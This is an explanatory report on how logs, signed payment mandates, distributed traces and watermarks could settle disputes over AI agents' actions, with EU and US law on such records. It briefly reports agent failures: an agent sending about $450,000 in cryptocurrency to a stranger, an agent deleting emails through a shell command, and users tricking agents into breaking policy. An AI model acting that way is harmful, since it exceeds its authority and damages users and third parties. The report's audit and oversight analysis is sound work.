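Someone other than the operator could also bear the loss. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, ask whether traces would let an insurer charge a sensible premium. A price based only on the product ignores the fact that the same agent may be harmless in a test environment and expensive in a bank. Xu and colleagues instead estimate the expected claim for each customer, task and trace:

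L = a × v × (1 − r) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), M)]

Here a is the chance of a claim, v is the attribution score, which measures how strongly the trace ties the loss to the agent, and r is the share of the loss that the customer bears. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible, M is the most the policy pays, and E is the expected value. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $180 loss, the attribution score is 0.9, the deductible is $50 and the customer bears no further share. The expected claim is then 0.01 × 0.9 × ($180 − $50), or $1.17. A poor record would lower v and therefore the amount the insurer expects to pay.

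In 25,000 simulated episodes, prices set by product missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for prices set from traces. The losses were calculated using written rules that drew on the trace and the customer's details, so a price based on the same information had a built-in advantage. Experts who audited the labels for 300 traces accepted 295 without changes. This suggests that the rules are reasonable, but Xu and colleagues note that it doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. Insurers have no published history of settled claims for AI agents that could confirm them.

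More accurate premiums did not reduce large losses. On 1,000 real traces from coding agents, the average of the worst 5% of losses fell by 72% when the trace also triggered a review or other safeguard before a risky action. This required reviewing 18.8% of the episodes and protected as well as a panel of AI reviewers that examined 51.3%. A trace may therefore save an insurer some checking, but the study didn't cover how insurers would investigate or settle claims.

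### What a signed payment mandate shows

Card payments already have a large system for disputes, and in July 2026 Visa announced that agents were making live purchases from independent merchants in Europe. A cardholder who objects to a charge can ask the bank that issued the card to reverse it, which is called a chargeback. The merchant may then submit evidence to defend the sale.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to supply some of that evidence. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed permissions, called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. If the user is present, she approves the final basket. Otherwise, she approves limits in advance, such as one shirt for under $30, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies must use ordinary code,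 not a language model, to check the purchase against the limits that apply to them.

In a dispute, a checker confirms the signatures, recalculates the hash of the merchant's signed basket, and tests whether the receipts belong to these two mandates. If everything matches, the documents are evidence of what the user approved and what each company saw. A program could easily establish that a $45 shirt exceeded the limit. The protocol would also help when the user told the agent only to look for a shirt, because the merchant should refuse an order without a valid mandate.

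A better record helps much less when the purchase was within the limits but the user didn't want it. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight. The ticket meets every condition the traveller set, but the connection leaves her only an hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. The mandates would show that the agent stayed within its limits, but not whether "a connection that I can actually make" was an unstated condition, since nobody wrote it down.

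The limits may also leave out something the user did say. The shopping agent works out what she wants and drafts the mandate, which she then approves on a trusted screen. AP2's FAQ describes the signed mandate as proof of intent that doesn't rely on interpreting a model's ambiguous output. That is true of the mandate's terms, but a model interpreted her request to write them. The Fortune article suggests keeping the original request with the approved limits so that investigators can compare the two.

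Mastercard developed a compatible system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that the system's audit trail will let the parties resolve disputes "quickly and fairly", but the article gives no measurements and no rules for deciding a dispute. The AP2 specification also does not cover dispute resolution or how long companies must keep the evidence.

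### Who pays for an unwanted purchase?

Visa already uses records to settle one kind of dispute. Visa says its Compelling Evidence 3.0 programme identifies cases where a cardholder took part in an online purchase and later called it fraud. In October 2025 Visa began to qualify some American transactions automatically, and it set a fee for each successful qualification, effective April 2026. The programme can protect a merchant from liability, but it addresses whether the cardholder took part. The traveller with the one-hour connection did take part, but she is disputing the agent's choice.

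Visa has written that purchases without a human present need new "liability frameworks" as well as signatures that prove intent. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for whatever an agent payment provider does, and require order confirmations to stay available for at least 120 days. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services, found no new dispute procedure for agents in those rules.

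A rule like that could make disputes between cardholder and merchant cheaper, because nobody would have to ask what the cardholder meant. But the cardholder might then pursue the company that provided the agent. Goodwin considers that relationship unsettled and expects the outcome to depend on "what the user said, what the agent understood, and what records exist". She might also tell her bank that the goods were not as agreed. Goodwin warns that buyers who merely regret a purchase have a reason to make this claim, and that the merchant usually bears the loss.

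TechRound reports that American Express promised to cover mistaken purchases made through registered agents. The parties then don't have to argue about which of them should pay, but someone still has to decide whether the purchase was a mistake or the buyer simply changed their mind.

### Disputes that need judgement

A program can settle a dispute only if both the rule and the relevant facts are in a form it can test.

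| Dispute | Record that would help | Can a program decide? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunded $250 under a $200 cap | The amount in the payment company's record | Yes |
| The agent issued a refund without asking for approval | A complete log with a field for approval of the exact refund | Yes |
| The customer wrote "whatever is quickest" | The full conversation | No, someone must interpret the words |
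| The flight met the traveller's limits but had an impractical connection | The mandate and the original request | No, unless a rule sets a minimum connection time |
| The customer says the replacement grinder was also faulty | Photographs or an inspection | No |

Operators can move some disputes into the first group by asking for explicit approval. If the shop's customer had to press a button marked "Refund $180", nobody would need to interpret "whatever is quickest". Most of the gain in the tau³-bench tests came from recording approvals this way. But customers would have to answer another question before every refund. Similarly, Goodwin says that requiring buyers to review each merchant's terms would reduce the risk of disputes but make shopping agents less attractive.

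Other questions can't be handled this way. In 81 of the tau³-bench runs that the tests missed, the violation depended on whether something the agent told the customer had any basis in the customer's messages or the tool results. In another 17, it depended on whether the agent should have handled the request at all. Both questions require someone to interpret language. Checking a promise about tool calls also can't show what an agent did inside a general-purpose tool. If an agent deletes emails through a typed system command, the test can show that the user didn't approve the command, but not which emails it deleted.

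Hua and colleagues examined nine reported incidents to see where their scheme would apply. A payment limit could have flagged the agent that sent about $450,000 in cryptocurrency to a stranger who had asked for about $320, but no predefined test could have determined whether another agent's article about a software maintainer was defamatory.

### Does cheaper filing lower the total cost?

In the cost model, extra disputes can cancel the savings from handling each one more cheaply. The available sources don't show how many more people would file if filing became cheaper. Research for Mastercard, cited by TechRound, forecasts 24% growth in chargebacks from their 2025 level, but that figure covers card payments generally and doesn't isolate the effect of agents or of cheaper filing. Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk* (2026) reports a prediction,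 not a measurement, from a company that sells dispute services.

The accuracy figures from Hua and colleagues show how cheap filing could encourage indiscriminate claims. Suppose the refund scheme pays $180, the agent breaks its promise in 1% of chats, and the tests detect 60% of violations and raise false alarms in 7.4% of the other chats. Someone who files against a random chat then has about an 8% chance of a payout. With a $1 bond, each claim earns an average of $13, so people would have a reason to challenge every chat. With a $60 bond, the same claim loses an average of $41.

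A bond also discourages customers with good claims, especially when records are poor. At the 18% detection rate for ordinary customer-service records, a customer whose agent did break the promise would lose an average of $17 by filing with a $60 bond. At the 60% rate for structured records, she would gain an average of $84. Better records could therefore let a scheme require a bond large enough to deter speculative claims without deterring good ones. These sums use benchmark rates, and the rates in real shops would differ.

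People may also learn which claims succeed. The same trace and settings always produce the same verdict, so a customer who found a harmless request that set off a false alarm could repeat it in new chats. Hua and colleagues allow payouts even when a user tricks the agent into breaking a rule, reasoning that the agent should follow its policy anyway. They also describe how an operator can cheat by triggering violations in its own sessions and paying the reserve back to itself before real users file claims.

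Recourse uses a different deterrent, making the loser of an arbitration pay the fees. Bindschaedler and colleagues took this rule from an existing arbitration service and did not test it. Card chargebacks put more of the burden on merchants, who can face penalties or lose their payment service if their chargeback rates are high. That may give merchants a reason to keep good records, but it doesn't stop a cardholder from filing a weak claim.

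Once filing and checking a claim cost almost nothing, wrong verdicts become the main expense. At a 7.4% false-alarm rate, each unfounded claim against the shop would cost it an average of $13.32 in mistaken payouts, over a thousand times the blockchain fees for the challenge and verdict. Extra claims from customers the agent wronged also raise the shop's bill, but those payouts compensate people who previously got nothing.

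## What goes wrong when an agent's work crosses several systems?

The refund dispute involves only a shop, its customer and a payment company. Suppose the shop instead sends a replacement grinder, and the delivery involves four organisations. The shop's agent passes the delivery to a delivery company's agent. That agent uses another firm's tool to check the address and book a van, and the tool places the booking through a courier's online service. The grinder goes to a flat the customer left a year ago, although she had given the shop her new address. The four organisations disagree about who should pay for another grinder.

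### Where the trail breaks

In this invented case, all four organisations may have kept honest records and still be unable to show who sent the parcel to the wrong flat.

| Break | What survives | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No shared identifier | Order A-20391 at the shop, job 7714 at the delivery company, booking C-5520 at the courier | Which booking belongs to which order, if the delivery company made several that minute |
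| Clocks that disagree | The shop logged sending the new address at 14:31:22, and the delivery company logged the booking at 14:31:20 | Whether the new address arrived in time |
| A delegate that keeps no log | The delivery agent's request to the address tool | What the tool did with the request |
| A shell command | The command, and a code showing that it finished without an error | Whether it replaced the new address with one from an old backup |
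| Text copied into an email | The words "address confirmed" | Which agent wrote them, and on what basis |

A clock error alone could reverse the verdict. If both clocks are right, the shop sent the new address two seconds too late, but if the shop's clock runs four seconds fast, the shop sent it at 14:31:18 and the delivery company had it before booking.

A shell command, an instruction typed to a computer's operating system, can start a program that changes thousands of files. A harness that logs only the command misses those changes. The ledger in *Hearsay* recorded them by monitoring the environment from outside. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool, AgentSight, which monitors both model traffic and effects on the operating system. Records from such tools contain less about what the agent was doing, so someone has to match each change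 to a step in the run. The tools also need access to the machine they monitor, and the shop doesn't have that access at the delivery company.

A missing log is easy to mistake for inactivity. OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source project for monitoring software, notes that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The receiver-signed receipts in *Notarized Agents* have the same weakness. An agent's owner who finds no receipts can't tell whether the agent was idle or working somewhere that issues none. The paper suggests regular "heartbeat" receipts from a chosen set of services, so that a missing one would be a warning, but it doesn't work out the details.

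Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and found that logging methods record an agent's own model and tool calls much more consistently than its interactions with other agents. Even when both agents in a handoff keep good records, something must show that the two entries belong together. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to a second, which chooses a third-party skill (a packaged set of instructions or code) that calls an outside service. The log shows the second agent's call but not who started the task or how the skill became involved. Even their Aegis prototype, which signs and chains its records, captures the immediate caller but not the full chain of delegation.

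### Shared identifiers

Engineers who run large websites have long dealt with requests that pass through many programs. Their usual solution, distributed tracing, would work as follows for the delivery:

1. The shop's harness creates a random identifier for the whole task and another for its own step.
2. It sends both with its request to the delivery company.
3. The delivery company's software keeps the task identifier, creates an identifier for its own step, and records the shop's step as the "parent".
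4. The address tool and the courier do the same.

Anyone who obtains all the records can then rebuild the task as a tree. The links also show some of the order of events without relying on clocks, because a request must come before the work it caused. If the shop sent the new address in a separate message, the links do not show whether it arrived before the booking. The delivery company could tell from its own log if it recorded when the message arrived, because the same clock would have timed both events.

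Kube Agentic Networking, a group within the Kubernetes project for running software across many machines, proposes using two existing web standards to track an agent's work across systems. Trace Context would carry the task and step identifiers, and Baggage would identify the agent and the user who gave it authority. Neither standard adds a signature, so a company could drop the identifiers or attach them to the wrong job. Passing a user identifier through every system also lets each company involved recognise the same customer, though the proposal allows operators to obscure it.

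A public log can supply timestamps that none of the companies control. *Notarized Agents* uses the log's time, not the signing service's own timestamp, to decide whether a receipt came before or after the service's key was revoked. Someone signing with a stolen key could backdate the service's timestamp but not the log's. However, the design lets services submit receipts after they have answered the agent. The log's time therefore shows only that a receipt existed by that time, and it could not reliably order two actions a few seconds apart.

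### A common format

Companies also need to describe their steps in the same way. OpenTelemetry's conventions for this list agreed field names and their meanings. Each operation becomes a "span", a timed record with a link to its parent span. A run typically has one span for the agent and, beneath it, one for each model call and tool call.

Several widely used products already export data this way. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* lists Microsoft's Copilot in VS Code, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Copilot exports full traces, Codex exports log events and measurements, and Claude Code's support for traces is still in beta. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, gives one commercial reason to adopt the conventions, which is that proprietary field names tie a company to one monitoring product because switching means adding monitoring to its software again. These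 are signs of adoption within companies, but they do not show how often one company passes its identifiers to another.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development". Field names have also changed. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes in each version. Version 1.37, for example, replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search across older and newer logs would need both names. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools.

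Some of the fields that a dispute between companies needs most are also the least settled. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a security blog post, describes the fields for model calls as stable enough to build on but those for agent identity and handoffs as experimental. It advises companies not to make their evidence depend on the experimental fields. Rival conventions such as OpenInference are also in use, and Kube Agentic Networking recommends converting their field names automatically.

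Wang and colleagues warn that converting two records can make them look alike even when they mean different things. The delivery company might record "success" when the courier accepts a booking, while the courier records it when someone receives the parcel. If a program put both into one "status" field, the shop could conclude that the grinder had arrived before anyone had collected it.

A trace in the right format may also lack the relevant fact. By default, the exports OpenTelemetry describes include details such as the model's name, token count and duration, but omit prompts and tool arguments because they may be sensitive. The delivery address would be in the tool arguments, so with the default settings the four organisations could link every step of the job and still not learn where the address changed.

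### When each company holds only its part

Gaps in records add up when a job passes through several organisations. If each of the four organisations keeps a usable record of 95% of its jobs, and the gaps are unrelated, only about 81% of jobs (0.95⁴) will have a usable record from start to finish.

When one system keeps no log, the logs from the systems on either side of it can sometimes show where an error happened. If the delivery company's log shows that its agent gave the tool the new address, and the courier's log shows that the tool booked the old one, the error happened inside the tool. Neither log supports that conclusion alone. Comparing them requires a way to match the job to the booking. Both companies also have to hand over their records, and a company has an obvious reason to refuse if its own log would put it at fault.

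Nobody yet has a general method for several parties, each with a partial trace and its own protection against tampering, to reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the complete record. Nian and colleagues list this as an open problem. The simplest practical answer may be a contract requiring the shop's delivery company to pass on identifiers, keep logs for a fixed period and produce the relevant entries in a dispute. The shop would find it harder to impose those terms on the courier or the toolmaker, with which it has no contract.

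### A comparison with securities trading

American securities markets already have a very large cross-company record, the Consolidated Audit Trail. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, regulators struggled to reconstruct trading that had passed through many firms. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 613, which led to the audit trail.

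Brokers and exchanges report each step of an order to a central database by the next morning. When one firm sends an order to another, both report an identifier for the handoff, which the database uses to link the two reports. Brokers must generally keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the national time standard, and exchanges within 100 microseconds. The four-second error in the delivery example would be 80 times the brokers' limit.

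Errors still occur under these rules. The plan that governs the system initially set a maximum error rate of 5% for reported data. The designers therefore did not expect perfect reports even from regulated firms, though this limit does not measure how often links actually failed. The system is also expensive, with an annual budget that had reached roughly a quarter of a billion dollars by the mid-2020s, excluding brokers' own reporting costs. In February 2025 the Commission exempted firms from reporting some of the most sensitive data, including the names, addresses and birth years of most individual American customers.

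The comparison is useful mainly for showing what linking records requires: common identifiers, strict clocks, a central database and a regulator that can compel firms to report. Companies that exchange work between agents have no equivalent regulator. Their work is also harder to standardise, because a share order has a limited set of fields and events, while a delivery agent may receive an instruction such as "leave it with my sister if I'm out". The audit trail's cost isn't a good estimate for agent records either, since it reflects the enormous volume of market data. Its budget is also little evidence of whether linked records make individual disputes cheaper, because the trail exists for regulators to monitor markets.

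### Recovering who wrote what

Sometimes only the final text survives, as with the words "address confirmed" in the email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a way to recover which agent wrote each part. Their method, implicit execution tracing, hides a statistical signal in the text as the agents write it:

1. Each agent has its own secret key. Whenever its model is about to choose a token, the software slightly raises some tokens' scores and lowers others' in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding tokens.
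2. An auditor who holds all the keys later tests every token in the finished text against each agent's pattern.
3. Single tokens reveal little, so the auditor averages the results over a sliding window of w tokens.
4. Where the best-matching agent changes, the auditor marks a boundary between two authors.

The averaged score for agent a at position t is

f(t, a) = (1/w) × [x_t(a) + x_(t+1)(a) + … + x_(t+w−1)(a)]

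where x_j(a) measures how well token j fits agent a's pattern.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent from the text alone. Without the hidden signal, two general-purpose language models identified less than a third correctly. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74% to 84%, so the improvement over the best alternatives is modest. The signal caused no clear loss of accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems, but this test used only one small model.

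A second experiment tested how well a language model could identify which agent had caused a failure, using transcripts of failed runs from the Who&When benchmark. With the agents' names intact, the model identified the right agent in 35% to 54% of cases across three standard prompting methods. When the researchers removed the names, accuracy fell to 0% to 4%. With names recovered from the hidden signal, it rose to 21.5% to 24.5%. Finding the exact step that caused the failure remained much harder, with 4% to 15% accuracy.

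The 82–87% and 21.5–24.5% ranges in *Auditable Agents* measure different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show how much accuracy the method loses when names are removed. The 82–87% is the share of tokens attributed to the right author, and the 21.5–24.5% is the share of failures blamed on the right agent, which is difficult even with a complete transcript. The fair comparison for the 21.5–24.5% is the 33% to 54% that the same method scored with names intact.

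The method works only if every agent has added its signal in advance and the auditor has the keys. The delivery company would have to cooperate before anything went wrong, and if it rented a closed model, the model's provider would probably have to add the signal. Heavy rewriting gradually removes the signal, and the researchers did not test deliberate attempts to erase or forge it. A phrase as short as "address confirmed" contains too few tokens for a reliable average. Even a perfect result would identify only the agent that wrote those words, which may not be the agent that changed the address.

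### Privacy and deletion

The simplest way to close many of these gaps would be for every company to keep and share full traces. Those traces would contain the customer's name, address and messages, and perhaps passwords or access tokens that an agent used. Each extra copy would expose this data to more people and give thieves another target. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting or encrypting records, and limiting who can see them, but they have not established which of these methods would leave enough detail for an audit.

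Hashing a delivery address would protect it little better than hashing a refund amount, since anyone with a list of the addresses in a town could hash them all and look for a match. In *Notarized Agents*, anyone who guessed an agent's access token could similarly hash it and find that agent's receipts in the public log, so the design requires tokens with at least 128 bits of randomness, which gives far too many possibilities to try.

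In that design, encryption hides the contents of each receipt, but anyone can still see which service signed it and which receipts share a token. An observer could therefore tell, without reading any receipts, that one agent had used the same courier forty times in a week.

Requests to delete personal data also conflict with tamper-evident logs unless the operator can erase the contents and leave the chain intact, as in *aiAuthZ*. An operator can also encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy that key to delete the data. In *Notarized Agents*, by contrast, one private key opens all of an owner's receipts, and losing it makes every past receipt unreadable. If the shop used such a key for all its customers, it could not delete one customer's data this way without losing everyone's. The shop also can't destroy keys for copies it doesn't control, so a deletion request has to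 reach the delivery company, the toolmaker and the courier as well.

### Records that expire

A linked record is complete only until the first system deletes its part. If the shop keeps its logs for a year, the courier for 90 days and the delivery company for 30, the full record is available for 30 days. If a customer complained after five weeks, the delivery company's logs, which connect the other two, would be gone.

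Model providers decide how long to keep their logs. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. According to Darinor, providers keep no copy for customers with "zero data retention" terms. Companies often choose these terms to protect privacy, but they lose a possible independent record.

Darinor therefore recommends that the operator save the complete input to each model call just before sending it, when all of it is in one place. If storage is tight, the operator can hash everything and keep full copies only of the parts hardest to reconstruct, such as search results and the agent's stored memories. The harness should be able to add to this archive but not read, change or delete anything in it. These copies can be large. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that the trace of one long task can exceed 100,000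 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure.

### The person at the other end

Suppose the delivery agent also cancelled a neighbour's collection to make room for the grinder. The neighbour never used an agent and has no account with the shop. The delivery company may have an excellent trace of the cancellation, but the neighbour sees only that the van didn't come.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* reviewed 63 papers and documents. Of these, 37 clearly described traces or monitoring, but only one clearly described a way for someone to challenge an action and obtain a review, and it covered AI systems in general, not a working agent. The sources were chosen for their technical detail, and one person did most of the coding, so the figures are not estimates of how companies behave. Companies may also have complaint procedures that they haven't published.

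A trace can contain everything a developer needs to find out why a run failed and still omit what the neighbour needs. A tool log might show that the agent cancelled a collection, but not whose request led to it, which rule allowed it or who can reverse it. Giving the neighbour the whole trace would not solve this, because it contains the customer's address and messages.

The paper instead proposes separate views of the same record, all linked to one action identifier. A developer could see the full run. The neighbour would see only the cancellation, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and how to have it corrected. This works only if somebody tells the neighbour that an agent was involved and supplies the identifier. If several companies were involved, they also have to agree on which of them will do this.

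## What do the law and the courts ask of these records?

A contract can require the delivery company to keep its logs, but the neighbour whose collection disappeared isn't a party to it. Legislation and court rules can protect people outside the contract. The EU has been writing rules on which records must exist and who loses if they don't. In the United States, the more developed rules cover getting a record from an opponent and presenting it in court.

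### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes logging duties only for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, border control and checks on whether a person can repay a loan. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product, such as a lift, that is covered by the product safety laws listed in Annex I. The shop's refund agent probably falls under neither annex, so these duties would not help the customer.

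| Provision | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The provider, which develops the system | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for the same period |

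Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor how it works. Article 12 lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

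For every other high-risk system, the Act lets the provider choose which fields to log. It doesn't require a hash chain, a signature or a copy held by a third party, so a system could meet the logging duty and still lack the records needed to settle a particular claim. The words "under their control" leave another gap. If a lender's agent runs on a hosted model, the model company may hold records that neither the agent's provider nor the lender controls.

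The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Article 111(2) exempts most systems already on the market by the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly.

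The delay was partly due to late technical standards, two of which concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, reached the formal draft stage in 2025. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU lists a finished European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. This presumption doesn't apply to drafts, or automatically to international standards.

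### Who loses when a record is missing?

In an ordinary civil claim, the person who sues has to prove the case, so a missing record tends to hurt the customer, even though the shop was responsible for keeping it. Under the private insurance scheme by Hua and colleagues, an operator that can't produce its trace loses instead, but courts usually want a reason before they rule that way.

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic records. It applies if a party should have kept a record for a current or expected lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can presume that the record was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the whole case against that party, only if the party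 intended to deprive its opponent of the record.

If the shop routinely deletes chats after three weeks and had no reason to expect a dispute, Rule 37(e) probably won't help the customer who complains after a month. She has a much better argument if the shop deletes the chat after she threatens to sue, though she would still need to show intent to get the strongest remedies.

### A product claim with and without a log

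The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts more of the risk on the manufacturer. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The previous law, from 1985, still governs claims over older products. The new directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not cover the $180 refund dispute.

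Suppose that in January 2027 a family buys a home agent that controls the heating. While the family is away during a frost, the boiler shuts off, a pipe bursts, and water ruins €8,000 worth of floors and furniture. The agent may have turned the boiler off by mistake, but somebody in the family may have told it to, or the power may have failed. The family has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage.

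With a usable log, the claim could go as follows:

1. The family gives the court enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a plumber's report and a phone alert showing that the boiler was off.
2. Under Article 9, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
3. The court can require a presentation that people can easily understand, which matters if the trace is very long.
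4. The log shows that the agent read a forecast of −9°C and then turned the boiler off without any instruction from the family. This is strong evidence of a defect.

The same log could defeat the claim by showing that someone in the family had chosen "heating off".

Without a usable log, the outcome depends on why there isn't one.

| Why the family has no log | Likely effect under Article 10 |
|---|---|
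| The manufacturer has it but fails to disclose it as ordered | The court presumes that the product was defective |
| The law required the product to have a means of logging, and it had none | The court can presume a defect because the product broke a mandatory safety rule; the directive's introduction gives missing logging equipment as an example |
| No law required a log, and none ever existed | The missing log alone creates no presumption |
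| The manufacturer deleted it before the claim | Unclear, because the disclosure duty covers evidence at the manufacturer's disposal |

The family's agent would probably be in the third row. The European Union's 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component", and its explanation excludes systems intended only for convenience or automation. A heating scheduler therefore seems unlikely to be high-risk under the AI Act, although another law might require it to keep a log.

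The family could still get a presumption of defect in two ways. It could show that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use, or persuade the court that a defect was likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. If the court accepts that the product was defective, it also presumes that the defect caused any damage typical of that kind of defect. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but it would have trouble doing so without a log of its own.

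These rules give manufacturers mixed incentives. A manufacturer with no duty to log might prefer to have no record of its agent's mistakes, but then it would also have no record that could show the family turned off the heating. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so a company that keeps its logs for only the AI Act's six-month minimum could have nothing left to disclose when the claim arrives.

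### What can a person refused credit find out?

Suppose the shop's customer lives in the EU and asks to pay for the replacement grinder in instalments. A lender's AI system gives her a low score, and the lender turns her down. Unlike the refund agent, a system that assesses whether people can repay a loan is on the Annex III list.

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles her to an explanation from the lender if the decision relied on the system's output, had a legal or similarly serious effect on her, and in her view harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an employee made the final decision. The article covers most Annex III uses but not critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

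Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed logging duties, but the rules that define high-risk systems are in the same chapter as those duties. It is therefore arguable whether she can use Article 86 before December 2027. If she can, the lender might owe her an explanation before the Act requires it to keep the logs behind that explanation.

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a related right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk.

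The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, the customer with the grinder might be told that she would have passed if she had lived at her address a year longer.

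If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The words "actually applied" mean that, to explain a decision from March, the lender needs the data and the version of the system it used in March. If it asks a language model in June why the March application failed, the answer may sound reasonable but describe a different process. If the lender had kept a simple scoring formula, it could calculate the exact effect of a longer stay at her address. With a hosted language model, it would face the problems of re-execution.

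The customer can also ask for a copy of her personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR, which could include her messages to the shop's agent. The copy could help her in the refund dispute, where Article 86 doesn't apply. She has no general right to the source code or to other customers' data. An explanation of a decision also doesn't establish that the decision was correct.

### Getting a log into an American court

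Suppose instead that the refund dispute reaches an American federal court and the shop wants to use its log as evidence. The judge and jury have to consider three issues.

| Issue | What it means for the log | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Is it authentic? | There is enough evidence that this is the log the shop says it is | The judge decides whether there is enough evidence, and the jury can still reject it |
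| Is it admissible? | It is authentic and relevant, and no other rule keeps it out | The judge |
| Is it true? | The events happened as the log records them | The jury, or the judge if there is no jury |

Companies used to need a witness in court to explain where a computer record came from, unless the other side agreed to accept it. Since December 2017, Federal Rules of Evidence 902(13) and (14) have let a qualified person certify the record in writing instead. The side offering the record must give the other side reasonable notice and let them inspect the record and the certification, so that they have a fair chance to challenge both.

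Rule 902(13) covers records that a system generates. An engineer could describe how the harness creates its log and certify that the process produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. A technician could certify that the stored log and the copy for the court have the same hash, which would show only that the copy is exact.

The certification also doesn't remove other objections. A draft explanatory note in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) states that Rule 902(13) "covers authenticity, but does not assure reliability". Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which proposes changes to these rules. Messages from people can also raise hearsay objections, because the hearsay rule limits the use of statements made outside court to prove that what they assert is true. That rule would not normally exclude the customer's own "yes,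 refund me" if the shop used it against her, but she could still argue that she never wrote it.

### Proposed rules for AI evidence

A log entry reading "refund, $180" records an event, but a program's conclusion that "this step caused the wrongful refund" is closer to an expert opinion, which Rule 702 requires to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Rule 702 clearly applies if an expert relies on the program in court, but it is less clear whether it applies if an employee just runs the program and presents the result.

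Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap by applying the same reliability requirements to AI output presented without an expert. It would probably not cover an ordinary receipt, but it might cover a language model's conclusion that a trace shows a violation of the shop's policy, or the result of a counterfactual replay.

The committee published a first version, which was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many people objected that the term "machine-generated" was too broad, so the committee redrafted the rule to cover only AI. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its result. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests with a low error rate. The party offering the evidence would also have to give its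 opponent advance notice.

The redraft's explanatory note would have judges consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A good replay log could therefore help get an AI system's conclusion admitted as evidence. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the method's reliability hasn't been shown, although an expert could overcome this with evidence about the system's training and error rate.

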